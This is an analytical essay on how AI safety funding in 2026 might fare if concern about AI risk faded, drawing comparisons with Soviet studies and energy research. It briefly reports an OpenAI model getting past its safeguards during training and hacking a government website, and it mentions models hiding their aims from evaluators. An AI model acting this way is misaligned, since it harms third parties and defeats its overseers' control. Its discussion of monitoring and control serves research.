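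The form of the new research money may matter more than the amount. In December 2008 the Pentagon introduced the Minerva Initiative, which offered social science grants in five narrow areas, mostly to established scholars who had already worked with the government. Engerman argued in *Jihadology* that the builders of Soviet studies had done better by paying for institutions and sources, such as the translations from the Soviet press they published in the 1950s with the CIA's help. In his SSRC essay he added that Minerva, like the National Council that distributed Pentagon money to Sovietologists, funded contract research rather than the training a field needs. When a contract ends, the funder has its reports, but the field may have no new language teachers or journals to continue the work.

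### The risk of choosing fields that shrank

Russian studies, energy research and nuclear security are poor evidence of how often fields decline when a danger fades, since people write about them largely because of their losses. Suppose 20 fields each depend on one danger, all the dangers fade, and six of the fields shrink. People write worried reports, surveys and histories about those six, but nobody writes about the other 14, which find new work. Someone who studies only the six will conclude that such fields always shrink, when the true rate is 30 percent.

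Fields that aren't tied to a danger shrink too. The number of American students taking German fell by a third between 2016 and 2021, and the letters that ended Title VI grants for Russian studies also ended them for African and Latin American studies. Some of the decline that looks like the effect of a fading threat therefore came from changes affecting universities in general at the time.

A fair test would follow every field that governments began to fund because of a single danger in, say, the 1950s and 1960s, including the fields that prospered. Comparing areas within one field is a partial substitute. The U.S. government began funding research on several kinds of energy in response to the same oil crisis, but their budgets later diverged. By the early 2020s, spending on energy efficiency was about 2.5 times its 1978 level after inflation, while spending on every other major area was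 below its 1978 level, according to Visualizing Energy's *Is U.S. Department of Energy spending aligned with the nation’s needs?*. The initial danger was the same for all of these areas, so it does not explain the difference.

### Whether to keep experts in reserve

If a danger has passed, a field funded to deal with it should usually shrink, because its specialists and money could be more useful elsewhere. The height of a boom is also a bad standard for judging later funding. Much of the Energy Department's early budget went to large demonstration projects such as coal liquefaction and the fast breeder reactor, and a smaller programme could have done without some of them. A 1990s review published by Harvard's Belfer Center called the decline in energy research explainable and "perhaps in some respects reasonable", although it also raised concerns about missed opportunities.

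Small grants can also keep weak organisations open for too long. Toma, who has closed an organisation herself, describes funders who keep a favourite grantee on "philanthropic life-support", with too little money to do its work well but enough to stay open. She thought MacArthur's exit might be a good moment for some nuclear groups to merge or shut down. SoGive, a group of charity researchers, commented under a post by Benjamin Todd that a minority of the experts they consulted thought MacArthur had left for good reasons. Most disagreed, but several of those who did worked for organisations that needed the money.

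The case for keeping a reserve is that a danger can return much faster than a country can train people to deal with it. Matlock expected rebuilding Soviet studies to take ten years, and in the hiring model it takes several decades. In *The Quiet Erosion of Nuclear Expertise in an Age of Competing Crises*, Gross gives the example of arms-control treaties, which trained generations of inspectors, analysts and diplomats. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and these specialists now have no obvious way to pass on their skills. If the two governments agree on another treaty in fifteen years, they may have few people who know how to verify it.

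The dispute depends on whether a reserve of specialists is worth its cost, which can be roughly calculated. Suppose the danger has a probability p of returning in any given year, and the specialists then have a probability q of making a useful difference, worth L dollars. A reserve that costs r dollars a year is worth funding if p × q × L is greater than r. Title VIII usually cost about $5 million a year. If p is 2 percent and q is one in four, L must be more than $1 billion. That is a lot for a grant programme to achieve, but it is less than a tenth of what the United States spent on aid and weapons dismantlement in the former Soviet Union in the decade after the collapse.

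The most doubtful number is q. Most specialists did not foresee the Soviet collapse or the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and officials often ignore the specialists they have. The danger may also return in a form the reserve was not trained for. But experts can be useful without predicting anything, for instance by reading the documents and telling officials which of their assumptions are wrong.

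On balance, the argument supports keeping a small reserve of whatever takes longest to replace, rather than keeping the field at its largest size. For Russia, that reserve means language teaching, libraries and a small but regular supply of new scholars. A funder can also pay for work that will stay useful. Longview Philanthropy funds research that puts detailed proposals "on the shelf" until politicians want them, and Energy Connects argues that steady funding in years of cheap oil lets researchers finish long projects and attempt harder problems. This reasoning does not justify the cuts in nuclear security or the recent cuts in Russian studies, because in both cases the danger had not passed.

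### What protected the survivors

An endowment is the simplest protection, since nobody has to vote for the money each year. But it protects only the work its interest can pay for, and even the endowed Havighurst Center expected to suffer when Title VIII lost its funding.

A permanent teaching post is better in some ways, because it supports a specialist for decades, whatever Washington is worried about, and the specialist teaches students who may become the next generation of specialists. But the post belongs to a department, which may hire a specialist in something else when the post falls vacant. A donor who wants the protection to outlast one career therefore has to specify the post's subject as well as pay for the post.

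Having several patrons helps if they have different reasons for giving. Suppose a centre has three patrons, each with a 10 percent chance of leaving in any year. The chance that all three leave in the same year is one in a thousand if their decisions are independent, but close to one in ten if they all respond to the same news. Russian studies had several patrons in 2009, and most of them cut back within five years. Nuclear groups that turned to governments when private money declined found government money shrinking too, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Reclaiming Relevance*. The new nuclear consortium includes foundations with different interests, which should help, though an applicant who fails to persuade the group may have few other funders to approach.

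Fields also survived by being useful for something else. After 1991, Gross writes, some arms-control scholars turned to preventing new countries and terrorists from getting nuclear weapons, and kept their funding through the 2000s while the wider field contracted. Russian departments could teach literature, which could attract students regardless of what the Kremlin was doing. Business can also be a reason to pay for expertise, but McCourt thinks too few companies had an interest in good relations with Moscow to help Russia specialists. Rutland replies in Russia Matters that Exxon, Boeing and McDonald's all made a lot of money there. Companies may therefore have profited from Russia without seeing a need to support the people who studied it.

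Support in Congress has protected energy research better than area studies. President Trump's budget request for fiscal 2026 would have reduced energy research by 32.5 percent, but Congress limited the cut to 2.6 percent in a bipartisan package, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Federal Energy Innovation Investment*. Title VI, which funds area studies, also had supporters in both parties, but the White House cancelled most of its money for that year.

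## Who supports AI safety in 2026, and for what reasons

AI safety is at a very different point from Russian studies, because its funding is growing much faster than its supply of trained people. Private donors, AI companies, governments and universities support it. Most of the private donors give because they fear a catastrophe. The other supporters also have reasons to fund it that would hold even if they thought a catastrophe very unlikely.

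### One donor behind several funds

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest private funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people) at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026, the funder committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

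Grantees will spend much of this money after 2026. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Coefficient's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The three grants total nearly $300 million.

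Coefficient gives two main reasons for moving so fast. It thinks AI could transform the world within a few years, although the head of its AI grantmaking is uncertain about this and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if the transformation takes longer. It also expects new donors to arrive, and wants organisations to be large enough to use their money well. The Ford Foundation had a similar expectation in the 1960s and so cut its support for area studies, but the new money never came. Coefficient's choice is kinder to its grantees, but if the new donors do not come, some organisations will have budgets that only Coefficient can fund.

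Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers, estimates what 13 funders gave in 2025 and expected to give in 2026. Its staff counts include only people who work on AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | 18 |
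| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | 11 |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | none | $45 million | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15 million | $40 million | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |
| Four smaller funders | about $7 million | $33 million | 6 |

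The table's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own, probably because Manifund counted every public grant from two funds that also pay for other kinds of work.

On these figures, Coefficient provided about 72 percent of the money in 2025 and would provide 54 percent of roughly $1.85 billion in 2026. The other funders together plan to give more in 2026 than all the funders, including Coefficient, gave in 2025. These totals are rough because some money is counted twice, when one funder gives to another, and several of the 2026 figures are targets. Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling that also covers animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had not published a list of the AI grants it was finalising in June. Excluding the foundation, Coefficient's share for 2026 rises to 62 percent.

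The field also depends on Moskovitz in ways that the table doesn't show. The Survival and Flourishing Fund used to distribute money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. In 2026 Moskovitz joined its main round and provided $29.0 million of the $63.1 million it recommended. He also tentatively offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, which Tallinn supports too. Both funds use outside evaluators, so a project that Coefficient rejects may still find support there. This helps protect the field from bad judgement by a single grant-maker, but it is much less protection if Moskovitz loses interest.

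Some newer funders are more independent. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from the big AI companies and their employees. In September 2026, the German investor Jan Beckers promised €50 million over three to seven years. Much more money could follow. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate of roughly $370 billion in gross philanthropic assets. Its model is meant to show how much less would reach AI safety after donors sell their shares, decide how fast to give and choose among causes.

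Some of any new money will probably come from shareholders in AI companies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the stock market in November 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock. Such donors would make the field less dependent on Tuna and Moskovitz, but a fall in AI share prices could hurt many of them at once. They might also hesitate to fund proposals that would reduce the value of their shares. Coefficient has tried to avoid this problem by donating its stakes in AI and biosecurity companies to a malaria charity by default.

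### Company teams and university grants

Nobody has a precise count of the people who work on AI safety. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 600 full-time workers did technical research and 500 did other safety work in 2025, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The count adds up staff at known organisations, and its author agreed to include some missing ones after a reader named them. On these estimates, the workforce grew by about 40 percent a year. Coefficient's commitments grew faster, doubling in 2025 and on course to almost triple in 2026, which is consistent with its complaint that it has more promising projects than people to work on them.

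Companies' spending on their own safety teams is harder to measure because the work overlaps with product testing and computer security, but it can be large. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, though smaller research projects continued. Dozens of engineers moved from improving its models to safety, security and compliance, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that more than 100 others were following them. Those 100 equal about a tenth of the whole field in the 2025 estimate, though some will do ordinary security work, such as repairing the company's own software. The figures come from an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so outsiders cannot easily check them.

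Companies also support outside work, often with computing power instead of cash. Nvidia, the chip maker, promised five years of computing power, which it valued at $250 million, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). Such a gift probably costs the company less than its stated value, and the recipients cannot use it to pay salaries.

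Outside funders pay for much of the safety research done at universities. AI Forge, a joint programme of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and the National Science Foundation, funds university work on several problems, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its latest awards are about $1.5 million each and last one year. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, awarded $10 million to 27 academic projects in 2025. The Future of Life Institute has paused its fellowships for doctoral students while it reconsiders them. Manifund reports on all three programmes.

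A one-year award is too short to train a doctoral student and does not create a professorship. Grants to area-studies centres had the same weakness. Coefficient granted $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute, which may bring some senior academics into the field. It approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation, much faster than universities appoint professors.

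### Two institutes that changed their names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and four months later the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Congress made a similar change in 1993, when it took "Soviet" out of the Title VIII act but kept funding the research.

The British institute has prospered under its new name. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, calls it the world's best-funded agency for testing advanced AI models, with £240 million from the government in 2025 and an annual budget of about £66 million. In October 2026 the Treasury promised another £120 million.

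HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) justified the money on grounds of security and growth, arguing that the country would gain economically from AI only if its infrastructure and businesses could withstand cyber, biological and other threats. But the institute did not narrow its work to fit that justification. It still runs the Alignment Project, which supports 60 projects with £27 million from the institute and its partners. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes the project's aim as AI that follows human intent and stays under human control, which is how a safety institute would have described it.

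The American centre has done much worse than the British one, although it too had only dropped the word "safety" from its name. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget and the same amount as Coefficient's first grant to Tsimerman. Officials hired and fired one director within days in April 2026, and his replacement resigned a few months later. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes these troubles.

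The question from Congress suggests that the centre kept publishing for some time after "safety" was removed from its name, so the renaming probably did not cause the silence. Unstable leadership and political control are more likely causes. Former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to the White House, and CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials would move there. Critics fear the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

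The centre changed its name again after President Trump told federal agencies in September to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to the order, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities".

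Some members of Congress want the centre to grow. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 to establish the centre in law and authorise funding. The bill proposes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, ten times the present budget. But Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) presents it as an attempt to lock in weak regulation before Democrats take control of the House in January. Authorisation also permits spending without guaranteeing it, and Title VIII had a permanent authorisation when the State Department stopped funding it in 2013.

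### Four reasons to pay

Fear of catastrophe is the main motive for most philanthropic funding of AI safety. Coefficient justifies its AI grants by saying that transformative AI may arrive soon and that the world is unprepared, and most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants aim to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity. Anthropic also listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in its stock market prospectus.

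Companies also support AI safety because they want products that work. In September 2026 it emerged that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. A company whose agent does this has a problem with its customers, and perhaps in court, whatever anyone believes about extinction. Customers can also press developers through contracts. In *United States*, a summary of new AI laws for businesses, Tam advises companies that use advanced models to review their contracts with developers for safety and reporting obligations. This commercial motive could last as long as people pay for AI agents. But customers mostly notice the failures that affect them, so the motive gives companies less reason to study dangers that only much more capable models would pose.

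The British government justifies its support for AI safety mainly by national security and growth, and national security is presumably why DARPA funds AI Forge. Governments will want to know what AI can do for hackers and weapon makers even if nobody expects AI to escape human control. But Title VIII kept its national security justification after the Soviet Union collapsed, and officials cut its funding anyway. Security also doesn't require alignment research. The British institute funds some, but a minister who wanted only protection against cyberattacks could end that funding without renaming the institute.

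The law also creates support for AI safety by requiring companies to pay for it. California has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and to fine companies that break them. Those rules require developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm and report serious incidents.

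Unlike Title VIII grants, the audits will not depend on annual government funding. A company subject to the Illinois law will have to hire an auditor in 2031 even if its managers and the people of Illinois are no longer worried. Lawmakers could repeal the requirement, or Congress could override state laws, but either would have to do so publicly.

The amount of work may be modest, however. If Illinois' law covers ten developers and each audit occupies 20 people for half a year, it would create the equivalent of 100 full-time jobs, about a tenth of the field in 2025. Auditors would check whether companies had followed their own procedures, which is useful but does not show how to align a more capable model. The European rules and companies' internal compliance teams would add more jobs, mostly of the same kind.

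The federal government has so far preferred voluntary promises. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), six companies that signed an accord with the White House in September 2026 agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the end of January. Several bills in Congress would make audits and incident reports compulsory, but none had become law by late November. Amodei wants such a law, arguing that voluntary measures will not bind every company. A law would suit Anthropic, which already pays for much of this work, but it would also make the company's safety spending harder to cut if its leaders or shareholders changed their minds.

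### Concern in late 2026

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), released on September 30, reported that 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Eighty-six percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. A week later, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported another national poll in which 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly.

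Fewer people think extinction is likely. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, from The Pulse of NH, reports an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos in which 33 percent saw a high risk of it. By comparison, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 65 percent a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. The extinction figure is lower than Quinnipiac's partly because people can be concerned about something they think improbable. Public worry about hacking could sustain support for the field even if interest in extinction faded, and it fits the reasons that governments and companies already give.

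The people who decide budgets were worried about AI too. An open letter on the subject, "Pacing the Frontier", had appeared in July. On October 22 governments and companies shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Two days later Britain announced its extra funding. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked the announcement to recent security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. On November 30, the day Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become.

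President Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax". But in October his administration gave a new task force 120 days to examine the risks and the federal response, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

There was therefore little sign by December 2026 that concern about AI risk was subsiding.

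## How AI safety would fare if concern about AI risk subsided

Public concern about AI rose so fast in 2026 that it could also fall fast. In David Shor's polling, discussed in the blogger Zvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, AI gained as much importance for American voters in one week that autumn as in the whole year before, but still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Concern could fall because AI progress stalls, investment collapses, years pass without a catastrophe, researchers judge the main problems solved, or politicians turn to other issues while the danger remains. Donors, companies and governments would react differently to each of these.

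### A stall or a crash

AI has had slumps before, in the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, when funders lost patience. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* (2025) argued that another slump was coming because companies had vastly oversold what their systems could do. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* cites the investor Harris Kupperman's estimate that the industry would need revenues of at least $320 billion a year for a decade to break even on what it invested in 2025. Investors were still buying Anthropic's shares a year later, but their confidence doesn't rule out a slump. Telecoms investors were confident in the late 1990s too, believing that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days when it was doubling every year, and the cable companies that survived lost 90 percent or more of their peak value.

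Progress could also slow without a crash. The forum post *What happens if we have another AI winter* quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who says the largest training run cost about $5 million in 2020 and that costs rose roughly 300-fold over the next five years. Another rise of that size would mean a $500 billion training run in 2030, which he thinks no company could afford. If AI has not transformed the economy by then, he expects "a bit of an AI winter".

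Donors would have less to give after a crash. The same post repeats Benjamin Todd's warning that the wealth of many AI safety donors rises and falls with AI shares. Suppose a foundation holds $10 billion of these shares and gives away $500 million a year, or 5 percent. If the shares lose 60 percent of their value, $500 million becomes 12.5 percent of what is left. The foundation could keep giving that much for a few years while it waited for prices to recover, but it would have to care a great deal about the cause.

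People in the field disagree about whether donors would keep giving. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* predicts that funding will not dry up, though the belief that human-level AI is imminent may lose credibility. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that many of the field's donors and staff come from.) *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* expects many funders to move on, journals to lose interest, and the young people who now find AI safety attractive to be put off by it. Both could be right about different donors. Those who gave before AI was fashionable have shown that they don't need a boom to give. The newer donors whom Coefficient Giving is counting on would often be giving AI shares, so they would be the first to have nothing left to give.

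AI companies can cut research and the training of new models at short notice while still selling existing ones. Safety work on future models would probably shrink too, while testing of current products would continue. Such cuts might only postpone the danger. One commenter on *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* had expected models in 2031 to use 200 to 400 times the computing power of those in use in late 2025, and thought a burst bubble might cut that to a third, or roughly 70 to 130 times. Google or another rich company could also buy its failed rivals' data centres and hire their researchers.

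Some campaigners would welcome a crash as a chance to regulate. *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that weakened companies would struggle to resist restrictions once journalists and the public had turned against them. One participant in the discussion of *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* wanted to use the lull in lobbying to pass controls on large models and agree international treaties. But the first post also argues that the AI safety field probably couldn't take the opportunity, because its leading people have spent years advising institutions about powerful AI, a subject nobody would take seriously just after a crash. It cites the renaming of Britain's AI Safety Institute as a sign that this approach was already failing, but that looks wrong now that the institute has prospered.

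After an AI crash, legislators would probably be more interested in protecting investors than in alignment, so the hope for regulation seems optimistic. A historian quoted by Transformer points to the rules Franklin Roosevelt introduced after the Great Depression, but those dealt largely with banks and stock markets.

### Years without a catastrophe

Years without a catastrophe should make people less worried, but how much less depends on how likely they thought one was each year. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50 percent chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that if it is, a catastrophe has a 10 percent chance of happening each year. Even if AI is dangerous, the chance of five years without a catastrophe is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. After those five years, the donor should put the chance that AI is dangerous at 0.59 / (0.59 + 1), or 37 percent. If the donor had instead put the yearly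 chance of catastrophe at 50 percent, the same five years should lower the chance they give to AI being dangerous from 50 percent to 3 percent.

Quiet years are therefore evidence mainly against predictions that disaster would come soon. Many in the field believe the danger comes from systems much more capable than today's. If they are right, even the fall to 37 percent is too large, because quiet years with weaker systems provide little evidence about stronger ones.

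The public is unlikely to make this distinction. *What happens if we have another AI winter* predicts that critics will use every failed forecast to dismiss the whole field, and some forecasts will be easy to find. In 2031, critics will remember that Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 drew a lot of attention, wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade" (quoted in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*).

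Donors have better reasons to stay. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, points out that people already expect advanced AI much sooner than they used to. In 2016 one writer spent 8,500 words justifying the claim that it had more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2036. Someone who now expects it in 2045 has "long timelines" but would have sounded alarmist ten years ago. Gary Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, attacks forecasts that AGI will arrive in two or three years, but he also wants society to work much harder on AI safety because 10 or 20 years is "not a lot".

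A brief test of this came in late 2025, when *MIT Technology Review* prepared a set of articles called "Hype Correction". According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among those who told the magazine why they were still worried. Coefficient, the largest donor, doubled its commitments to AI safety that year and kept increasing them. A few months of scepticism in the press evidently did not put it off, though ten years of scepticism might.

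A longer quiet period would help those who regard AI as a "normal technology". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to spread gradually, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and people to stay in control of it, though they present this as the median outcome rather than a certainty. They also argue that no threshold of capability will bring sudden effects.

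If donors and ministers adopted this view, some AI safety funding would be redirected and some would disappear. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reduce uncertainty about AI and make society better able to withstand attacks and accidents, which would justify funding testing and computer security. But they think drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make matters worse, so research on that difficulty would lose its main justification.

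*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, objects to setting some dangers aside as "speculative" and to waiting until a danger is close before preparing for it. Jack Matlock made a similar argument for Soviet studies in 1983. The case for preparing early is stronger the longer preparation takes, and nobody knows how long alignment research will take.

Companies would keep paying for work that makes their products reliable, and governments would keep paying for national security. Projects that donors fund because they think time is short would bear most of the loss.

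### Problems that researchers judge solved

If researchers found a reliable way to make AI systems do what people intend, most alignment research should end. Donors could move their money to other causes, since many already support several. Companies and governments would still need people to apply the method to each new model and check that it had worked, as airlines employ safety inspectors even though engineers know how to build safe aircraft.

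It is hard to see who could be trusted to announce that alignment had been solved. Alignment researchers would have a reason to keep finding problems, because a solution would make their jobs unnecessary. A company that wanted to release a model would have a reason to say the problem was solved. Sovietologists never had this difficulty, because nobody thought their research could end the Soviet Union.

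Researchers might also agree on the facts but disagree about whether the problem has been solved. The AI Futures Project disputes the claim that people can make AI safe enough by controlling it, for instance by monitoring it and limiting what it can do, without aligning its goals with their own. A company that believes in control could close its alignment team and say the main problem was solved, while most alignment researchers thought they had barely started. It would then have dismissed the people most likely to notice if it was wrong.

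### Politicians who lose interest

Political neglect of AI safety would most resemble the cuts to Russian studies in 2013 and 2025, when officials reduced grants even though Russia was still a rival. AI safety would lose less money than Russian studies did, at least in the United States, where the federal centre for testing AI has a tiny budget compared with what private donors give. The loss would be greater in Britain, where the government funds a much larger institute.

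Donors could replace the government's money, but a private institute cannot read classified intelligence about how other countries use AI or legally force a company to hand over a model. Companies would have less reason to spend on safety if they no longer expected strict laws. Audits required by state law would continue, though a regulator with a small budget might not read them carefully.

In autumn 2026 many American politicians were only beginning to pay attention to AI risk. Zvi quotes a magazine's account of a meeting that Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had arranged with one member of Congress. About six members came by, and they asked basic questions such as how much time they had. People who discovered the subject this recently have not yet built committees, careers or budgets around it, so they could drop it easily.

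Even governments worried about AI risk may neglect some safety work. The Knight First Amendment Institute's May 2026 paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that resilience depends on ordinary policymaking, which the US federal government does badly. Officials also find it easier to justify intervening in a few AI companies than in society at large.

Brian Jackson (2026), writing for RAND in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that managing risk and becoming more resilient should be central to how a country competes in AI. This gives politicians a reason to fund safety that does not depend on fear of extinction, and it could appeal to a government that considers warnings about AI a hoax. But a government that cares mainly about competition may also decide to develop AI faster and worry about the risks later.

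### Which parts of the field have other customers

Security would suffer least of any part of the field. Companies would still have to protect their models from theft, and everyone else would still have to protect their computers from people who use AI to break into them. Universities already employ professors of computer security, and a large industry sells security services. For most people in security, the work would barely change, although they might stop preparing for attacks that an AI system launches without being told to.

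Businesses also want to know whether an AI agent will delete their files, and governments and auditors will need tests too. Routine testing would therefore continue, but there are fewer buyers for tests of a model's rarer abilities, such as hiding its aims from the people evaluating it.

Interpretability is an intermediate case. A company can use it to find out why a product goes wrong, and computer science departments can hire interpretability researchers as machine learning specialists. But a department that lost its interpretability researcher could hire someone who studied something else, as political science departments often did when they lost a Russia specialist.

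Theoretical alignment researchers study, often with mathematics or philosophy, how to make systems that do not yet exist follow human intentions. Their work has almost no commercial customers, so donors matter more to it than to any other research. Some of these researchers could hold posts in mathematics, philosophy or computer science, where colleagues would judge them on the quality of their proofs or arguments. That would give them some protection, but they might have to change subject to get promoted.

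AI policy institutes could survive more easily than their work on catastrophic risk. Governments will need advice about how AI affects jobs, competition and electricity use whether or not they worry about extinction, and an institute can move its staff to those subjects. IREX, which had run the Soviet exchanges, prospered after the Cold War by taking on other work. An AI policy institute might likewise prosper but no longer work on AI safety at all.

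Training fellowships have the least protection. A fellowship pays a newcomer for a few months of supervised work, and its value depends on whether somebody will hire them afterwards. Funders can end a fellowship programme by not admitting the next group, without dismissing permanent staff. FLAS fellowships at least paid students who were also working towards a university degree.

The table gives rough judgements of how much of its funding each part would lose. Nobody has measured these losses.

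| Part of the field | Stall or crash | Quiet years | Problems judged solved | Politicians lose interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Moderate | Small | Small | Small |
| Testing of models | Moderate | Small | Small | Large for government testing, otherwise small |
| Interpretability | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Small |
| Theoretical alignment | Large | Large | Large | Small |
| Policy institutes | Large | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
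| Training fellowships | Large | Large | Large | Moderate |

Theoretical alignment does better than testing in the last column because governments provide little of its funding. In the other three cases, it has almost no other source of funding if donors leave.

### How quickly the field would shrink and recover

The hiring model for Russian studies assumed that specialists stayed for an average of 30 years. For AI safety, we can assume an average of five, because workers can move easily to technology companies and few have permanent posts. If hiring halved, the field would then shrink to 84 percent of its old size after two years and 68 percent after five. With an average stay of 30 years, the same declines would take 12 and 30 years.

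The assumption that hiring halves may also be too mild. Universities rarely dismiss tenured professors when grants end, but a nonprofit that loses its main donor has to lay people off. The last column of the table shows what happens if the average stay also drops to three years.

| Years after the cut | Hiring halves | Hiring halves and people stay three years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 66% |
| 5 | 68% | 43% |
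| 10 | 57% | 32% |

Both columns assume a field that starts at a constant size, but AI safety has been growing by about 40 percent a year. If a fifth of its workers leave each year, it must be hiring about 60 people a year for every 100 it has. Halving that to 30 would slow its growth to 10 percent, and the field would shrink only if hiring fell by more than two-thirds. To match the first column, hiring would have to fall from 60 to 10. Lower concern might therefore slow growth at first, which would be easy to miss and would mostly hurt people trying to enter the field.

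Recovery could also be fast. If hiring returned to normal after five years and newcomers needed one year of training, the field would reach its low point of 65 percent of full size in year six, then close half the gap in about three and a half years. If it hired at twice the normal rate, it would be back to full size in about a year and a half.

AI safety could plausibly regain its old headcount after a decline, because there is a good supply of machine-learning engineers. A reply to *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* suggests that AI researchers who lose their jobs in a crash could move into safety work, if their skills transfer and somebody will pay them. An experienced engineer can probably learn to test models within months, but learning to decide which research is worth doing takes much longer, so the field could still be short of people to lead it.

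Recruits would also cost more if they were less afraid. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes Matthew Khoriaty, who turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship with Pivotal, an AI safety nonprofit, at a third of the pay, because "the world is at risk". If Pivotal had to match Amazon's offer, the same budget would pay for a third as many people. A crash would make engineers cheaper, but donors would have less to spend. If concern faded while AI companies thrived, donors might have plenty of money but get much less for it.

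### Where the comparison with Soviet studies breaks down

The Soviet Union ended publicly, on a known date. Most federal grants for the field survived, but the collapse gave foundations an obvious occasion to review their funding. No comparable event would show that AI risk had passed. A stock market crash would show that investors had been too hopeful, and after a decade without serious incidents people would still argue about the next one. Donors could therefore stop funding AI safety one at a time, each for a sensible reason, without anyone deciding that the field had finished its work.

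Some of AI safety's funders also build the systems it studies. Unlike the Soviet government, which did not employ American Sovietologists, AI companies employ many safety researchers, give others computing power, and have made some of the field's donors rich. This usefully links funding to the danger, since a company racing to build more capable models can usually afford more safety work. But the company can also decide which research to stop, and the people who know most about its models may depend on it for their salaries.

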